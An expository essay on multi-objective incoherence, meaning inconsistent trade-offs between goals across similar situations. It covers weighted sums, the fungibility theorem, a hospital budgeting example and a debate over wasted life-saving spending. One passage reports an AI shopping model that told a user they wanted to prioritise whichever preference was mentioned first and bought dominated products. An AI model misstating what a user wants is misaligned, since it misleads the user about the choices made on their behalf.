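# Multi-objective incoherence: how an agent comes to trade off its goals inconsistently in similar situations

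## Objectives, trade-offs and what it is to weigh them inconsistently

An agent with several goals can rarely maximize all of them at once, so it gives up some of one to get more of another. Multi-objective incoherence is the fault of making this trade at very different rates in two situations that are alike in every way that matters. No single set of priorities then explains both choices, and the agent can end up with less of everything than it could have had.

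The agent may be a person, a firm or a machine. Most of the vocabulary comes from multi-objective optimisation, the mathematics of maximising several quantities together. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operators want to produce power, keep farms supplied with water and avoid floods. Storing more water over the winter helps the farms but raises the risk of a flood. Each of these goals is an *objective*, which is something the agent wants more of, measured by a number. For floods, the number would be the chance of not having one. A *context* is a situation in which the agent chooses from a particular set of options. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in every context, either by picking one option or by assigning probabilities to several.

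### Two deliveries

Suppose a delivery robot has two jobs today, with the same kind of parcel, the same distance and the same kind of street. For each job it can take one of three routes, and each route has a score for safety and a score for speed:

- Route A: safety 10, speed 0
- Route B: safety 7, speed 7
- Route C: safety 0, speed 10

One option *dominates* another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. None of the three routes dominates another, because B is faster but less safe than A, and C is faster but less safe than B. All three therefore lie on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of available options that no other available option dominates. Someone who didn't know the robot's priorities would have no grounds for calling any of the routes a mistake.

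Suppose the robot takes A on the first job and C on the second. If both jobs count equally and the scores add up, its total is (10, 10). If it had taken B twice, its total would have been (14, 14), which is four points better on both safety and speed. The two jobs allow six different totals, from (20, 0) for A twice to (0, 20) for C twice, and (10, 10) is the only one dominated by another.

On the first job, the robot chose A over B, giving up 7 points of speed to keep 3 points of safety. On the second, it chose C over B, giving up 7 points of safety to gain 3 points of speed. It therefore gave safety much more weight relative to speed in the morning than in the afternoon.

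### Which weights support which route

An agent needs a further principle to rank the options on a Pareto frontier. The simplest is a *weight vector*, a list of non-negative numbers, one per objective, with at least one of them above zero. The agent multiplies each objective by its weight and adds the results to get a single score. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on a chat interface for multi-objective problems, traces this weighted-sum method to Zadeh in 1963. The method is one form of *scalarisation*, which is any rule that turns several objectives into one score.

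If the weights on safety and speed sum to 1, the safety weight w alone determines how the routes rank, because the speed weight is 1 − w. Route B scores 7w + 7(1 − w), which is 7 whatever w is. Route A scores 10w, so it matches or beats B only when w is at least 0.7. Route C scores 10(1 − w), so it matches or beats B only when w is at most 0.3.

| Route | Score | Safety weights under which it comes top |
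|---|---|---|
| A (10, 0) | 10w | 0.7 and above |
| B (7, 7) | 7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| C (0, 10) | 10(1 − w) | 0.3 and below |

The right-hand column lists each route's *supporting weights*. A and C have none in common. A robot that takes A on one job and C on the other must have given safety a weight of 0.7 or more when it chose A and 0.3 or less when it chose C.

The ratio of two weights gives the *trade-off rate*, the amount of one objective that the agent gives up for one more unit of another. *A fungibility theorem*, an online essay on why an agent should add its values up linearly, describes this ratio as a price. Here the rate is (1 − w)/w points of safety per point of speed. Choosing A over B fits only a rate of 3/7 or lower, while choosing C over B fits only a rate of 7/3 or higher, more than five times as much.

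Choices usually reveal only a range of possible weights. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introduction to decision theory, illustrates this with a hospital administrator who accepts every way of saving a life for under $500,000 and rejects every one above $600,000, with no options in between. His choices fit any price between those two figures, and he need not have one in mind. Similarly, an observer who sees the robot take B on every job learns that w lies between 0.3 and 0.7, but not whether the robot's software contains a weight at all.

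*Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Bachtler, 2026) proves the general facts behind the table. An outcome's weight set component is the set of weights under which that outcome is optimal. The paper shows that, under mild conditions, each component is convex (it has no gaps or dents) and two components can meet only along a shared face. With two objectives, the components are intervals and the shared face is a single point, such as the 0.7 at which A and B tie. With three, the components are patches that tile a triangle.

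Some options on the Pareto frontier have no supporting weights. *ParetoChat* calls them by their standard name, *unsupported*. Suppose B is replaced with a route that scores (4, 4). Neither A nor C dominates it, but for any w, at least one of them has a weighted score of 5 or more, while the new route's is 4. An agent that chooses such an option can act the same way in similar cases and still be wasteful. A robot that took the new route on both jobs would total (8, 8), whereas taking A once and C once would total (10, 10).

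### A working definition

"Multi-objective incoherence" is not an established term, but it can be defined with concepts from decision theory and multi-objective optimisation. Suppose an agent chooses one option in each of several similar contexts, and no chosen option is dominated by another that was available in the same context. The choices are incoherent if no single set of strictly positive weights on the objectives gives every chosen option a weighted sum at least as high as those of its alternatives.

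To apply this, one works out the supporting weights for each choice and checks whether they overlap. A and C have no overlap, so the pair is incoherent. A and B overlap only at 0.7, so a robot that takes one of each passes, and nothing dominates its total of (17, 7). Waste like that in the delivery example occurs whenever there is no overlap, by a theorem that *A fungibility theorem* credits to Stuart Armstrong.

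The weights have to be strictly positive because a zero weight can lend support to a dominated option. If the menu had a fourth route with scores of (10, 3), that route would dominate A. But a robot that put all its weight on safety would score both routes at 10, so A would still count as "supported". Bachtler notes that only strictly positive weights ensure that the top-scoring option is undominated.

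The definition is limited to similar situations because even an agent with one fixed weight will often act differently in different situations, and should. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models such an agent with a task objective and a conduct objective. In each situation, each objective favours its own action by some margin, which the paper calls the stakes. The designer fixes a weight w, and the agent uses it to add up the two objectives, so it does the task when w times the task stakes exceeds (1 − w) times the conduct stakes, and otherwise takes the action that the conduct objective favours. Its actions can therefore change with the stakes even though its priorities are fixed. Sometimes the priorities should change too, for instance when one of the parcels is fragile. This is not incoherent under the definition, since the two jobs are then no longer alike in what matters.

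*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the published account closest to this fault. It describes a person who mentally combines two competing utility functions using some weight. The weight may vary between decisions, so she may prefer x to y on one occasion and y to x on another, which violates the usual axioms of rational choice.

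### Why one choice never gives it away

Each of the robot's choices is sensible on its own. An observer would conclude that the robot was cautious from the first job alone, or that it was in a hurry from the second alone. The fault lies in the combination of choices, so it can be found only by comparing them.

People do something very similar with money. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) gave participants two decisions at the same time. The first was between a sure gain of £2.40 and a 25% chance of gaining £10. The second was between a sure loss of £7.50 and a 75% chance of losing £10. Many people take the sure gain and gamble on the loss, and each choice is reasonable on its own. Together they give a 25% chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. The opposite pair of choices gives the same odds of gaining £2.50 or losing £7.50, which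 is ten pence better in either case.

With small real stakes, 28% of participants picked the worse pair. When Rabin and Weizsäcker laid out the four possible combinations side by side, nobody in the laboratory did, and in a survey of the American public the share fell from 66% to 6%. For another set of decisions in the survey, it fell only from 50% to 29%, which the two economists could not explain. This is only a parallel to multi-objective incoherence, since the participants had one objective, money, and were inconsistent in their attitude to risk. But the structure is the same, and so is the remedy of showing people the choices together, which stops most of them from making the mistake.

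An agent can come to weigh its objectives differently from one case to the next if more than one part of it makes decisions. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes robots in which a short-range controller and a long-range planner put slightly different weights on risk, time and energy. In the same spot, the controller's output is to cut the corner and the planner's is to take the detour, so a robot that simply follows the most recent output will switch back and forth between the two.

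Irrelevant details can also set the weights. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shop on a simulated marketplace with 2,112 products. The request named two preferences, such as a lighter laptop and a longer battery life, and gave neither priority. The researchers changed only the order in which the request mentioned them. When one preference came first, the model bought the product that was best on it, among those it had inspected, in 45 of 50 runs. When the other came first, the model bought the product that was best on that one in 41 of 50. This doesn't prove that the weights changed, because the model may not have inspected the same products in every run, and it could consistently choose either favourite if it valued the two exactly equally. But such large changes from word order alone are hard to explain with any fixed weights. The model also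 claimed that the user wanted to prioritise whichever preference came first, which suggests that the order set the weights.

### Faults that look similar

*Circular preferences* are a fault in how an agent ranks options, and an agent can have them without having any objectives. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, and so will pay a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple and then accept free swaps until the mushroom slice comes back. The robot has no such loop within either job. It can rank the routes A, B, C on the first job and C, B, A on the second, and both are proper rankings. Alice, from the same essay, is closer to the robot's case. She starts with 8 apples and 1 orange, then trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, one orange for 2 apples, and another orange for 3 apples. Each trade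 looked harmless, but she finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange, three apples fewer than she started with.

*Choosing a dominated option on a single menu* is a cruder error, which an observer can detect from one choice. A robot that takes A when the (10, 3) route is open gives up 3 points of speed and gains nothing. The model in the marketplace experiment made this error too. In every task, Li and colleagues included exactly one product that met all the requirements and was best on every stated preference, but in the word-order test the model never bought it. The model always stopped within the first three of 88 pages of results. Its purchases were therefore dominated choices on the full catalogue, although they made sense among the products it had looked at.

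An agent with stable weights can still make *random errors*. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for this in its notion of coherence. Each object has a fixed score, and the larger the gap between two objects' scores, the more likely the agent is to pick the higher-scoring one. By that paper's formula, a robot with equal weights, which scores B at 7 and A at 5, would choose B about 88% of the time and mistakenly choose A the other 12%.

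Over a couple of jobs, slips and inconsistent weights can produce the same choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* models the person's weight as a random draw around an intended value, with a parameter s that controls how tightly the draws cluster. If the robot's weight were drawn this way around equal weights, it would choose one A and one C on about 2% of days with s at 10, and on 18% of days with s at 2, where every weight is equally likely. Repeating the jobs distinguishes the two cases, because a robot whose weight varies randomly will scatter its choices on both jobs, while one whose weights depend on the job will keep choosing A for the first and C for the second.

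*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) uses "incoherence" in a different sense. It splits a model's errors into bias (consistent pursuit of the wrong outcome) and variance (inconsistency when the model repeats the same task). Its "error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the robot's owner wants B on both jobs, and the robot always takes A on the first and C on the second. The robot's error-incoherence is zero because it never varies, even though its weights are as incoherent as they could be.

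Bad but stable weights are a different problem from inconsistency. A robot that takes C on both jobs collects (0, 20), and a safety weight of 0.1 explains both choices. Its owner may well be appalled, but the robot is consistent, and consistency arguments don't determine how much safety should count. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a restaurant agent trained to care about the number of meals it serves and the satisfaction of its customers. Better ingredients mean better meals but fewer of them. For some fixed trade-off between the two attributes, the agent's best plan is to serve as many meals as the budget allows and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

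## Why inconsistent weights waste something the agent values

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a hospital administrator who has $100 million and many ways to spend it on saving lives. He cares only about how many lives he saves and not at all about money. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three people. A new liver for a five-year-old boy costs $1 million and saves one. Training nurses to insert central lines hygienically costs $10,000 and saves an expected 100.

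He still has to act as if a life had a price. Suppose he buys the liver and turns down the dialysis machine. He has paid $1 million for one life and refused three at about $33,000 each. If he bought the machine instead, he would save two more people and have $900,000 left for others. He can make a swap like this whenever he has bought a life for more than the price of one he refused. Once no such swaps remain, a single price divides the lives he buys from the lives he doesn't.

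This reasoning can fail when an option is large and the administrator can't buy part of it. One of Yudkowsky's examples would save 100,000 people for $200 million, which is only $2,000 a life but twice the whole budget. In another, the administrator has $4 million left and spends it on saving 8 people, because saving 15 would cost $5 million. He has paid $500,000 a life after refusing lives at $333,000. This is a mistake only if he could free another $1 million by giving up fewer than seven lives elsewhere. The single price per life is exact only when each option is small compared with the budget.

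Yudkowsky then gives the agent a second objective, so that it values saving children and saving old people differently. In one place it gives up saving 8 old people to save 2 children, and in another it gives up saving 1 child to save 2 old people. If it makes the first trade once and the second trade twice, it saves the same number of children as if it had made no trades, but 4 fewer old people. This leaves it worse off no matter how much more it values a child's life.

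Alice, the fruit trader who ends up three apples short, loses out in the same way because she buys oranges at 4 apples each and sells them for less. Her first trade makes sense only if she values an orange at 4 apples or more, and her second only if she values it at 2 or less.

### The theorem

These examples suggest a general rule that an agent whose choices fit no consistent set of weights could have had more of something it values without giving up anything else. *A fungibility theorem*, a 2013 post by Nisan on the web forum LessWrong, restates Stuart Armstrong's version of this rule. The theorem concerns a set of policies and n functions, v₁ to vₙ, each of which scores every policy on one objective. Its one condition is convexity, which means that for any two policies p and q in the set and any fraction λ between 0 and 1, some policy in the set must score λvᵢ(p) + (1 − λ)vᵢ(q) on every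 objective i.

Given that condition, if no policy dominates p, then p maximises c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ for some non-negative constants c₁ to cₙ, at least one of which is positive. If all the constants were zero, the claim would be trivial, because the sum would be zero for every policy and so every policy would maximise it.

To apply this to an agent that faces many contexts, let a policy's score on an objective be the expected total for that objective across all the contexts. The proof then has five steps.

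1. The agent can mix any two policies by tossing a weighted coin at the start and following whichever policy comes up. The expected totals of the mixture lie on the straight line between the totals of the two policies. The set of achievable totals, T, is therefore convex.
2. Let t be the total of the policy the agent has chosen, and suppose that nothing dominates it. Let D be the set of all points that beat t on every objective. With two objectives, D is the quadrant above and to the right of t. D is convex too, and it has no point in common with T, because a common point would be the total of a policy that dominates the chosen one.
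3. Between two convex sets with no common point there is always a hyperplane, which is a straight line when there are two objectives and a flat plane when there are three. T lies on one side and D on the other. Since t belongs to T and is also the corner of D, the hyperplane passes through t.
4. Draw an arrow at right angles to the hyperplane, pointing towards D. Its coordinates are the weights. None of them is negative, because D extends without limit in the direction of each objective, and with a negative weight some points of D would end up on the wrong side. They are not all zero, because an arrow has some length. No point of T lies beyond the hyperplane, so no achievable total has a higher weighted sum than t.
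5. The total is a sum over contexts, so its weighted sum is also a sum over contexts. If some other option had a higher weighted score in one context, the agent could switch to it there, change nothing else, and beat t. That would contradict step 4. The same weights therefore support the agent's choice in every context that it has some chance of meeting.

If the delivery robot takes A on one job and B on the other, its total is (17, 7). A line through that point also passes through (20, 0) and (14, 14). At all three points, 7 times safety plus 3 times speed equals 140, and no pair of routes scores higher. The weights are therefore 7 and 3, or 0.7 and 0.3 when scaled to sum to 1. No such line exists for the robot that takes A and then C, because (14, 14) is higher than its total of (10, 10) on both safety and speed.

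*Proof of fungibility theorem* (Nisan, 2013) obtains the hyperplane as the limit of a sequence of other hyperplanes, a longer argument with the same conclusion. It also notes that the result applies only to a finite list of objectives and doesn't guarantee that an undominated policy exists, although one does if the set of totals is closed and bounded.

### Ruling out zero weights

The definition of multi-objective incoherence requires strictly positive weights, while this theorem allows some of them to be zero.

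When the set of achievable totals has a curved edge, a policy can be free of waste even though no strictly positive weights support it. Suppose the totals fill a disc, with safety on the horizontal axis and speed on the vertical axis. No other point dominates the topmost point, because every other point has less speed. But the tangent there is horizontal, so the topmost point maximizes the weighted sum only when safety has zero weight.

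Finite menus rule this out. When there are finitely many contexts with finitely many options in each, the set of totals has flat sides and corners, like a cut gemstone. For such sets a stronger result holds, which is standard in linear optimisation: *a policy is undominated exactly when one strictly positive weight vector supports all its choices.*

Half of this is easy to prove. If every weight is above zero, a policy that dominated the chosen one would have a higher weighted sum, so the chosen one would not have maximized that sum.

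For the other half, the directions in which the agent could move its total away from t form a cone. Since T has finitely many corners, the cone has flat sides and contains its own boundary. Because nothing dominates t, the cone contains no pure gain, meaning a direction that improves at least one objective and worsens none. A cone like this can't come arbitrarily close to a pure gain of a given size without containing one, so some hyperplane has the whole cone on one side or on its surface, and every pure gain strictly on the other side. More safety with no change in speed is a pure gain, so safety must have a weight above zero, as must every other objective.

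With finite menus, then, an agent has a better policy available if and only if its choices are incoherent. This result depends on the theorem's other assumptions, some of which are hard to satisfy.

### When the objectives don't add up

The proof treats ten points of safety as worth the same wherever they turn up and however much speed comes with them. A commenter on the post gave a case where this goes badly wrong. Someone needs both food and water, and the number of days she survives is

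0.001 × food + 0.001 × water + the smaller of the two.

Suppose a person needs one unit of food and one unit of water a day to survive, and she can have either 1,000 units of one or 100 units of each. Any fixed weights on food and water favour 1,000 units of one, which would leave her dead in a day, while 100 units of each would keep her alive for 100 days. Yet tossing a coin between all food and all water gives her an expected 500 units of each, so the coin toss dominates 100 units of each in expected totals, even though she would die in a day whichever way it landed.

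Other commenters replied that survival is her real objective and that food and water are only means to it. That seems right. Measured in days of life, 100 of each is the best option, and there is no trade-off to make. But whoever lists the objectives then has to avoid listing things that are valuable only in combination, because applying the theorem to such a list leads to bad choices.

The answer would reverse if she could store her supplies. Given the same offer twice, she could take food once and water once and have 1,000 of each, whereas taking the balanced option both times would give her 200 of each. Alternating between extremes is therefore a mistake only when she needs both food and water on every occasion and can't carry them over. The delivery robot's expected accidents add up across jobs, but the benefits of its speed may not, because a customer who waits too long for medicine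 gains nothing from someone else's quick delivery.

Fairness causes a related problem because it can break the convexity condition. A parent with one sweet and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the sweet to either child outright. The toss then has value of its own, so a mixture of the two policies is worth more than their average. In the comments, Nisan proposed assuming that the agent has a coin, that its objectives do not depend on the coin itself, and that both agent and coin are outside the world those objectives measure. The theorem then holds, but it does not cover people who care how a decision is made.

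### Probabilities and advance planning

Expected totals require a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the contexts the agent may meet. The prior matters mainly for correcting the fault, because it affects which policy would do better. Detecting the fault only requires checking whether a single weight vector supports every choice, and the answer doesn't depend on the exact probabilities as long as every context has some chance of occurring.

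Suppose nine in ten of the robot's jobs are the kind where it takes A, and the rest are the kind where it takes C. Its average per job is (9, 1). Taking B every time would average (7, 7), which is faster but less safe. To gain on both objectives, the robot could take B on every job of the rarer kind and on one in nine of the others, which averages (9.4, 1.4). An owner with no idea of the frequencies could tell that the robot was wasting something but not how to stop it. If the owner's beliefs about the frequencies later change, a different policy may look like the improvement.

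The agent must also choose its policy before it starts. Once the robot has taken A in the morning, its possible totals for the day are (20, 0), (17, 7) and (10, 10), and none dominates another. So choosing C in the afternoon is not a mistake, given the options that remain. The waste appears only when we compare plans for the whole day, before the robot has made its morning choice.

Nisan's post explicitly assumes that the agent can choose a policy today for the rest of its life, bind itself to that policy and ignore the difficulty of computing it. One commenter thought that these were large things to ignore, and that it was not unreasonable for him to keep the imperfect decision-making evolution had given him. That position is fair for a person but weaker for a robot, because its designer does choose a policy in advance.

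### What randomisation adds

If the robot can't toss a coin, the achievable totals may be separate points, and step 1 of the proof fails. On the earlier menu of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), alternating between the extremes beats taking the middle route twice, but the robot can't alternate on a single job. In that case, only a coin toss between the extremes beats (4, 4), with an expected score of (5, 5). Without the coin toss, nothing dominates the middle route, even though no weights make it the best choice.

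The toss gives either (10, 0) or (0, 10), never (5, 5). An agent for which either outcome would be a disaster has good reason to refuse the toss, like the woman who needs both food and water. When the choice is repeated, the agent can get the same average without the gamble.

The waste can also be hard to see when the stakes are unequal. Suppose the robot takes (10, 0) over (7, 7) on one small job and (0, 100) over (70, 70) on one job with ten times the stakes, with no other routes available. The first choice needs a safety weight of at least 0.7 and the second a weight of at most 0.3, so the weights are inconsistent. But the robot's total is (10, 100). As in the hospital administrator's problem with large options, the other combinations, (7, 107), (80, 70) and (77, 77), are not better on both counts.

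The robot can solve this problem by randomizing on the large job. If it always takes (7, 7) on the small job, and takes (70, 70) on the large one with a probability of one in ten, keeping its present route otherwise, its expected total rises to (14, 104). It doesn't need to randomize if it does ten small jobs for each large one, because its present habits would then total (100, 100) and the balanced routes would total (140, 140). So the case for consistent weights is strongest for an agent that makes many small decisions and weakest for one that faces a single large decision.

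### Good procedures without fixed weights

In the comments on *A fungibility theorem*, Wei Dai objected that an agent could choose well without fixed weights. He described a decision procedure as a function that takes a menu of options and returns one. A procedure could return an undominated option every time and yet need different weights for different menus, so no fixed weighted sum would reproduce its choices. He had in mind rules from bargaining theory, which look for a compromise between the objectives on each menu. Another commenter, kilobug, made the same point in terms of logic. Even if each choice fits some set of weights, it doesn't follow that one set fits them all.

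Nisan replied that once the agent has a prior over the menus it will face, it can work out what each procedure would yield in expectation. By that measure, a procedure that can't be matched to one set of weights is dominated. In effect, the agent makes a single choice of policy from a single menu. The delivery robot, for example, picks an undominated route on each job and still ends the day with less than it could have had.

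Dai replied that this establishes only "as if" weights. An agent could use a bargaining rule to choose an undominated policy from among whole policies, and an observer could then work out which weights fit it. A maximiser programmed with those weights would only repeat work already done in applying the bargaining rule. With a different prior, the same rule might lead to a policy that fits different weights. Nisan came to agree on the main point, and added to one comment that an agent whose policy happens to maximise a function need not have computed any expected values.

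Dai is right that the theorem is about behaviour and not machinery. The robot that takes A and then C is still wasteful, however its behaviour came about, but Dai's point does undermine the advice to pick some weights and start maximising. If the robot's owner gave safety a fixed weight of 0.9, the robot would take A on both jobs and total (20, 0). That total is undominated, but it is no improvement for someone who valued the 10 points of speed in the old total of (10, 10). The robot reaches (14, 14), and gains on both goals, only if the weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. The owner has to look at the frontier first to know that, and Nisan conceded that the theorem doesn't help anyone do so.

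### Harsanyi and Wald

The fungibility theorem is close to a theorem about societies that John Harsanyi proved in 1955, with objectives in place of a society's members. Harsanyi assumed that every member ranks gambles by expected utility, that the society does too, and that the society is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. He proved that the society's utility function is then a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. Nisan notes that Harsanyi assumes the society already has a utility function, whereas in the fungibility theorem the agent's utility function follows from the fact that no other policy dominates the agent's policy.

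The second is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an online encyclopedia entry, summarizes it for an agent that has a utility function, doesn't know which of several possible worlds it is in, and receives observations that rule some of them out. Every undominated strategy then looks like that of an agent that starts with consistent probabilities for the worlds and updates them by Bayes's rule. Possible worlds take the place of objectives, and the hyperplane gives probabilities instead of weights. Nisan points out that the proof is basically the same as that of the fungibility theorem. However, neither theorem justifies having both a prior and a utility function without assuming one of them. Wald's theorem starts with a utility function and gives the agent a reason to have a prior, while the fungibility theorem does the reverse.

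### An estimate of the cost in lives

Tammy Tengs and John Graham, of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, tried to measure this kind of waste in American spending on health and safety. They used data from an earlier survey, *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams and colleagues, 1995), which gathered published economic analyses of measures that reduce the risk of early death and revised the estimates where possible to make them comparable. The survey covered 587 measures. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins.

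National figures were available for 185 of the measures. For each, Tengs and Graham asked experts what share of its intended recipients had received it as of 1992. They then compared actual spending with the pattern that would save the most years of life for the same money. The National Center for Policy Analysis (NCPA), an American think tank, published Tengs's own account of the results. The 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life, while the best use of the same money would have saved 1,230,000.

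Getting there would have meant funding every measure that cost less than about $600,000 per year of life saved and none that cost more, just as the hospital administrator would. Tengs's example shows how far actual spending was from a single price. Controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved, while screening black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved. Moving $45,000 a year from emission control to screening would have paid to screen the fifth of those babies who weren't screened. That would have added 192 years of life, while the plant workers would have lost about three days in total.

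*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling, 2002) reports an estimated loss of 60,200 lives a year. The country could instead have saved the same number of lives as it already did for $31.1 billion less. That is more than the total cost of the measures, which is possible only because some of them save more money than they cost.

Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, reported those figures to attack them. She found that the Environmental Protection Agency had put only 11 of the 90 environmental measures among the 185 into effect. Tengs had said that the study assumed zero uptake for only 20 of the 185 measures, so it must have counted at least 59 unissued rules as if someone were following them. If nobody is spending money on a rule, there is no money to move to measures that would save more lives. Tengs replied that, according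 to the experts, some firms had adopted such controls voluntarily. Heinzerling thought it implausible that firms would volunteer for controls that cost millions of dollars per life saved, and in *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response* she complained that Tengs and Graham had still not disclosed which rules they meant or what uptake they had assumed.

Tengs (2002), in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, stood by the finding that moving money to more cost-effective measures would save more lives. Heinzerling's criticism makes the 60,200 figure unreliable, but it doesn't refute that finding. The gap between $236 and $5.4 million doesn't depend on the disputed rules either, since Tengs lists the phosphorus regulation as fully in force. The 60,200 figure also covers the loss from spending by many hospitals, firms and agencies, each with its own budget. Even if each had used a single price internally,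 the total would still have fallen short because their prices differed.

Heinzerling also objected that the study counted only money and years of life. Environmental rules usually protect ecosystems as well as people, and in many cases preventing cancer is not their main purpose. An agency that put a steady value on clean rivers would therefore seem to weigh money against years of life inconsistently, because it would pay much more per year of life for rules that also protected rivers. Tengs answered that medical and safety measures have uncounted benefits too. Heinzerling agreed, but doubted that the omissions cancel out, because a safety measure such as a helmet law does not protect ecosystems.

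## When similar situations may call for different choices

An agent can look inconsistent even to an observer who takes all its goals into account, because the same priorities can lead to different choices when the options differ.

### Equal rates, unequal shares

Suppose an editor has 100 minutes to check two reports. In t minutes she catches 4√t errors in the first report or 3√t in the second, and all errors matter equally to her. She catches the most errors by spending 64 minutes on the first report and 36 on the second, even though giving each report 50 minutes looks more consistent.

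| Minutes on each report | Errors caught | One more minute on the first would catch | One more minute on the second would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 and 36 | 32 + 18 = 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50 and 50 | 28.3 + 21.2 = 49.5 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 36 and 64 | 24 + 24 = 48 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The last two columns are the slopes of the two formulas, 2/√t and 1.5/√t. If the editor splits her time equally, moving a minute from the second report to the first catches 0.28 more errors in the first and 0.21 fewer in the second. Moving more time keeps increasing the total until the slopes are equal, at 64 minutes on the first report and 36 on the second.

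The slopes are the rates at which she trades time for accuracy, and they have to be equal across the two reports. If she splits her time equally, the rates differ. Two editors with one report each could divide the time correctly without speaking to each other, as long as both knew the right rate. If each were told to stop when another minute would catch less than a quarter of an error, they would stop at 64 and 36 minutes.

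With the equal split, the editor's rates differ by a third, yet she catches only 1% fewer errors than she would with the best split. Even with the reversed split, she catches only 4% fewer. Near the best split, moving a minute from one place to the other barely changes how many errors she catches, so an agent has good reason to accept slightly unequal rates when perfect consistency is hard to achieve.

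### Sudden switches

Fixed weights can also make behaviour change abruptly. Suppose the delivery robot gives safety a weight of 0.68 and speed a weight of 0.32. Its usual routes have safety and speed scores of (10, 0), (7, 7) and (0, 10), which give weighted totals of 6.8, 7 and 3.2, so it takes route B. Then the city improves a crossing on route A, raising that route's safety score from 10 to 10.5. Route A's total is now 7.14, so the robot switches to it, giving up all 7 points of speed because of a half-point change in route A's safety score.

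The robot's priorities haven't changed. At these weights, 7 points of speed are worth about 3.3 points of safety. Route A used to offer 3 more points of safety than B, which was too few to make up for its slower speed. Now it offers 3.5, which is enough. The robot's choice changes sharply only because no route lies between A and B. If the routes formed a smooth curve, the robot would have moved only a little way along it.

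The switch is coherent because a single safety weight can explain both choices. Choosing B on the old menu fits any weight from 0.3 to 0.7, and choosing A on the new one fits any weight from 0.667 up, so a weight of 0.68 fits both. A robot that does the opposite, choosing A before the improvement and B after it, makes a jump about as big. But its first choice requires a weight of at least 0.7 and its second a weight of at most 0.667, so no single weight fits both. Its total is (17, 7), compared with (17.5, 7) for the robot that switched to A. The size of a jump is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent is incoherent.

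### When any detail can serve as an excuse

In these examples, only the options differ. An agent whose priorities seem to change with the circumstances is harder to judge, because someone has to decide whether the circumstances justify the change.

The designer of the robot that chose A in the morning and C in the afternoon could defend it by claiming that safety in the morning and safety in the afternoon are separate objectives, and likewise for speed. The robot then has four objectives and a total of (10, 0, 0, 10), while taking B twice would give (7, 7, 7, 7). Neither total dominates the other, so under this description the robot has wasted nothing. If every occasion has its own objectives, the same defence works for any agent whose individual choices each have strictly positive supporting weights, however much its trade-offs differ between occasions.

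Philosophers call deciding when two outcomes count as different the problem of individuating outcomes. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) discusses it using an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. His preferences are circular, yet they make some sense. The usual repair is to split staying at home into two outcomes, one cowardly and one not. His preferences then form an ordinary ranking, with the cowardly stay at home at the bottom and the other at the top.

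Fixed weights can produce Maurice's choices. Suppose he has two objectives, comfort and courage, and weights them equally. Home scores 3 for comfort, Rome 2 and mountaineering 1. Every option scores 0 for courage, except that home scores −3 when the alternative is mountaineering. Home then beats Rome 3 to 2, Rome beats mountaineering 2 to 1, and mountaineering beats home 1 to 0. Home's courage score depends on the alternative, but the weights stay the same.

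Filipović's other character, Herb, is harder to defend. Herb chooses between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen, and his only aim is a higher return. He hates buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, hates buying Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, and likes buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault, so his preferences also go in a circle. But if "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" counts as a different outcome from "Fiat when the alternative is Renault", the circle disappears, just as Maurice's did. Anyone with circular preferences can use the same excuse, so a ban on circular preferences would rule nothing out.

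Broome concluded that, besides requiring consistency, we need to judge which differences matter. He proposed that two outcomes count as different only if some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice makes an outcome worse, so Maurice's preferences pass this test. Filipović replies with a version of Maurice who would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains and would feel silly for having refused to climb one. If feeling silly is a good enough reason to count the outcomes as different, it's hard to see why Herb's hatred isn't. Otherwise, someone has to explain why not, and Filipović thinks no one has done this without assuming the answer.

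The philosopher James Dreier proposed asking the agent instead. Maurice's preferences are rational if he cares about what he turned down, but not if he just hadn't noticed the circle. Dreier would test this with a choice Maurice could never actually face, between mountaineering and staying at home when Rome was the only option he turned down. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects that this tests only one pair of options. Mamou's example is Mauricette, who has the same circular preferences as Maurice, but hers arise because she feels homesick in Rome when she could have stayed at home. She would fail the test, though her reason seems as good as Maurice's.

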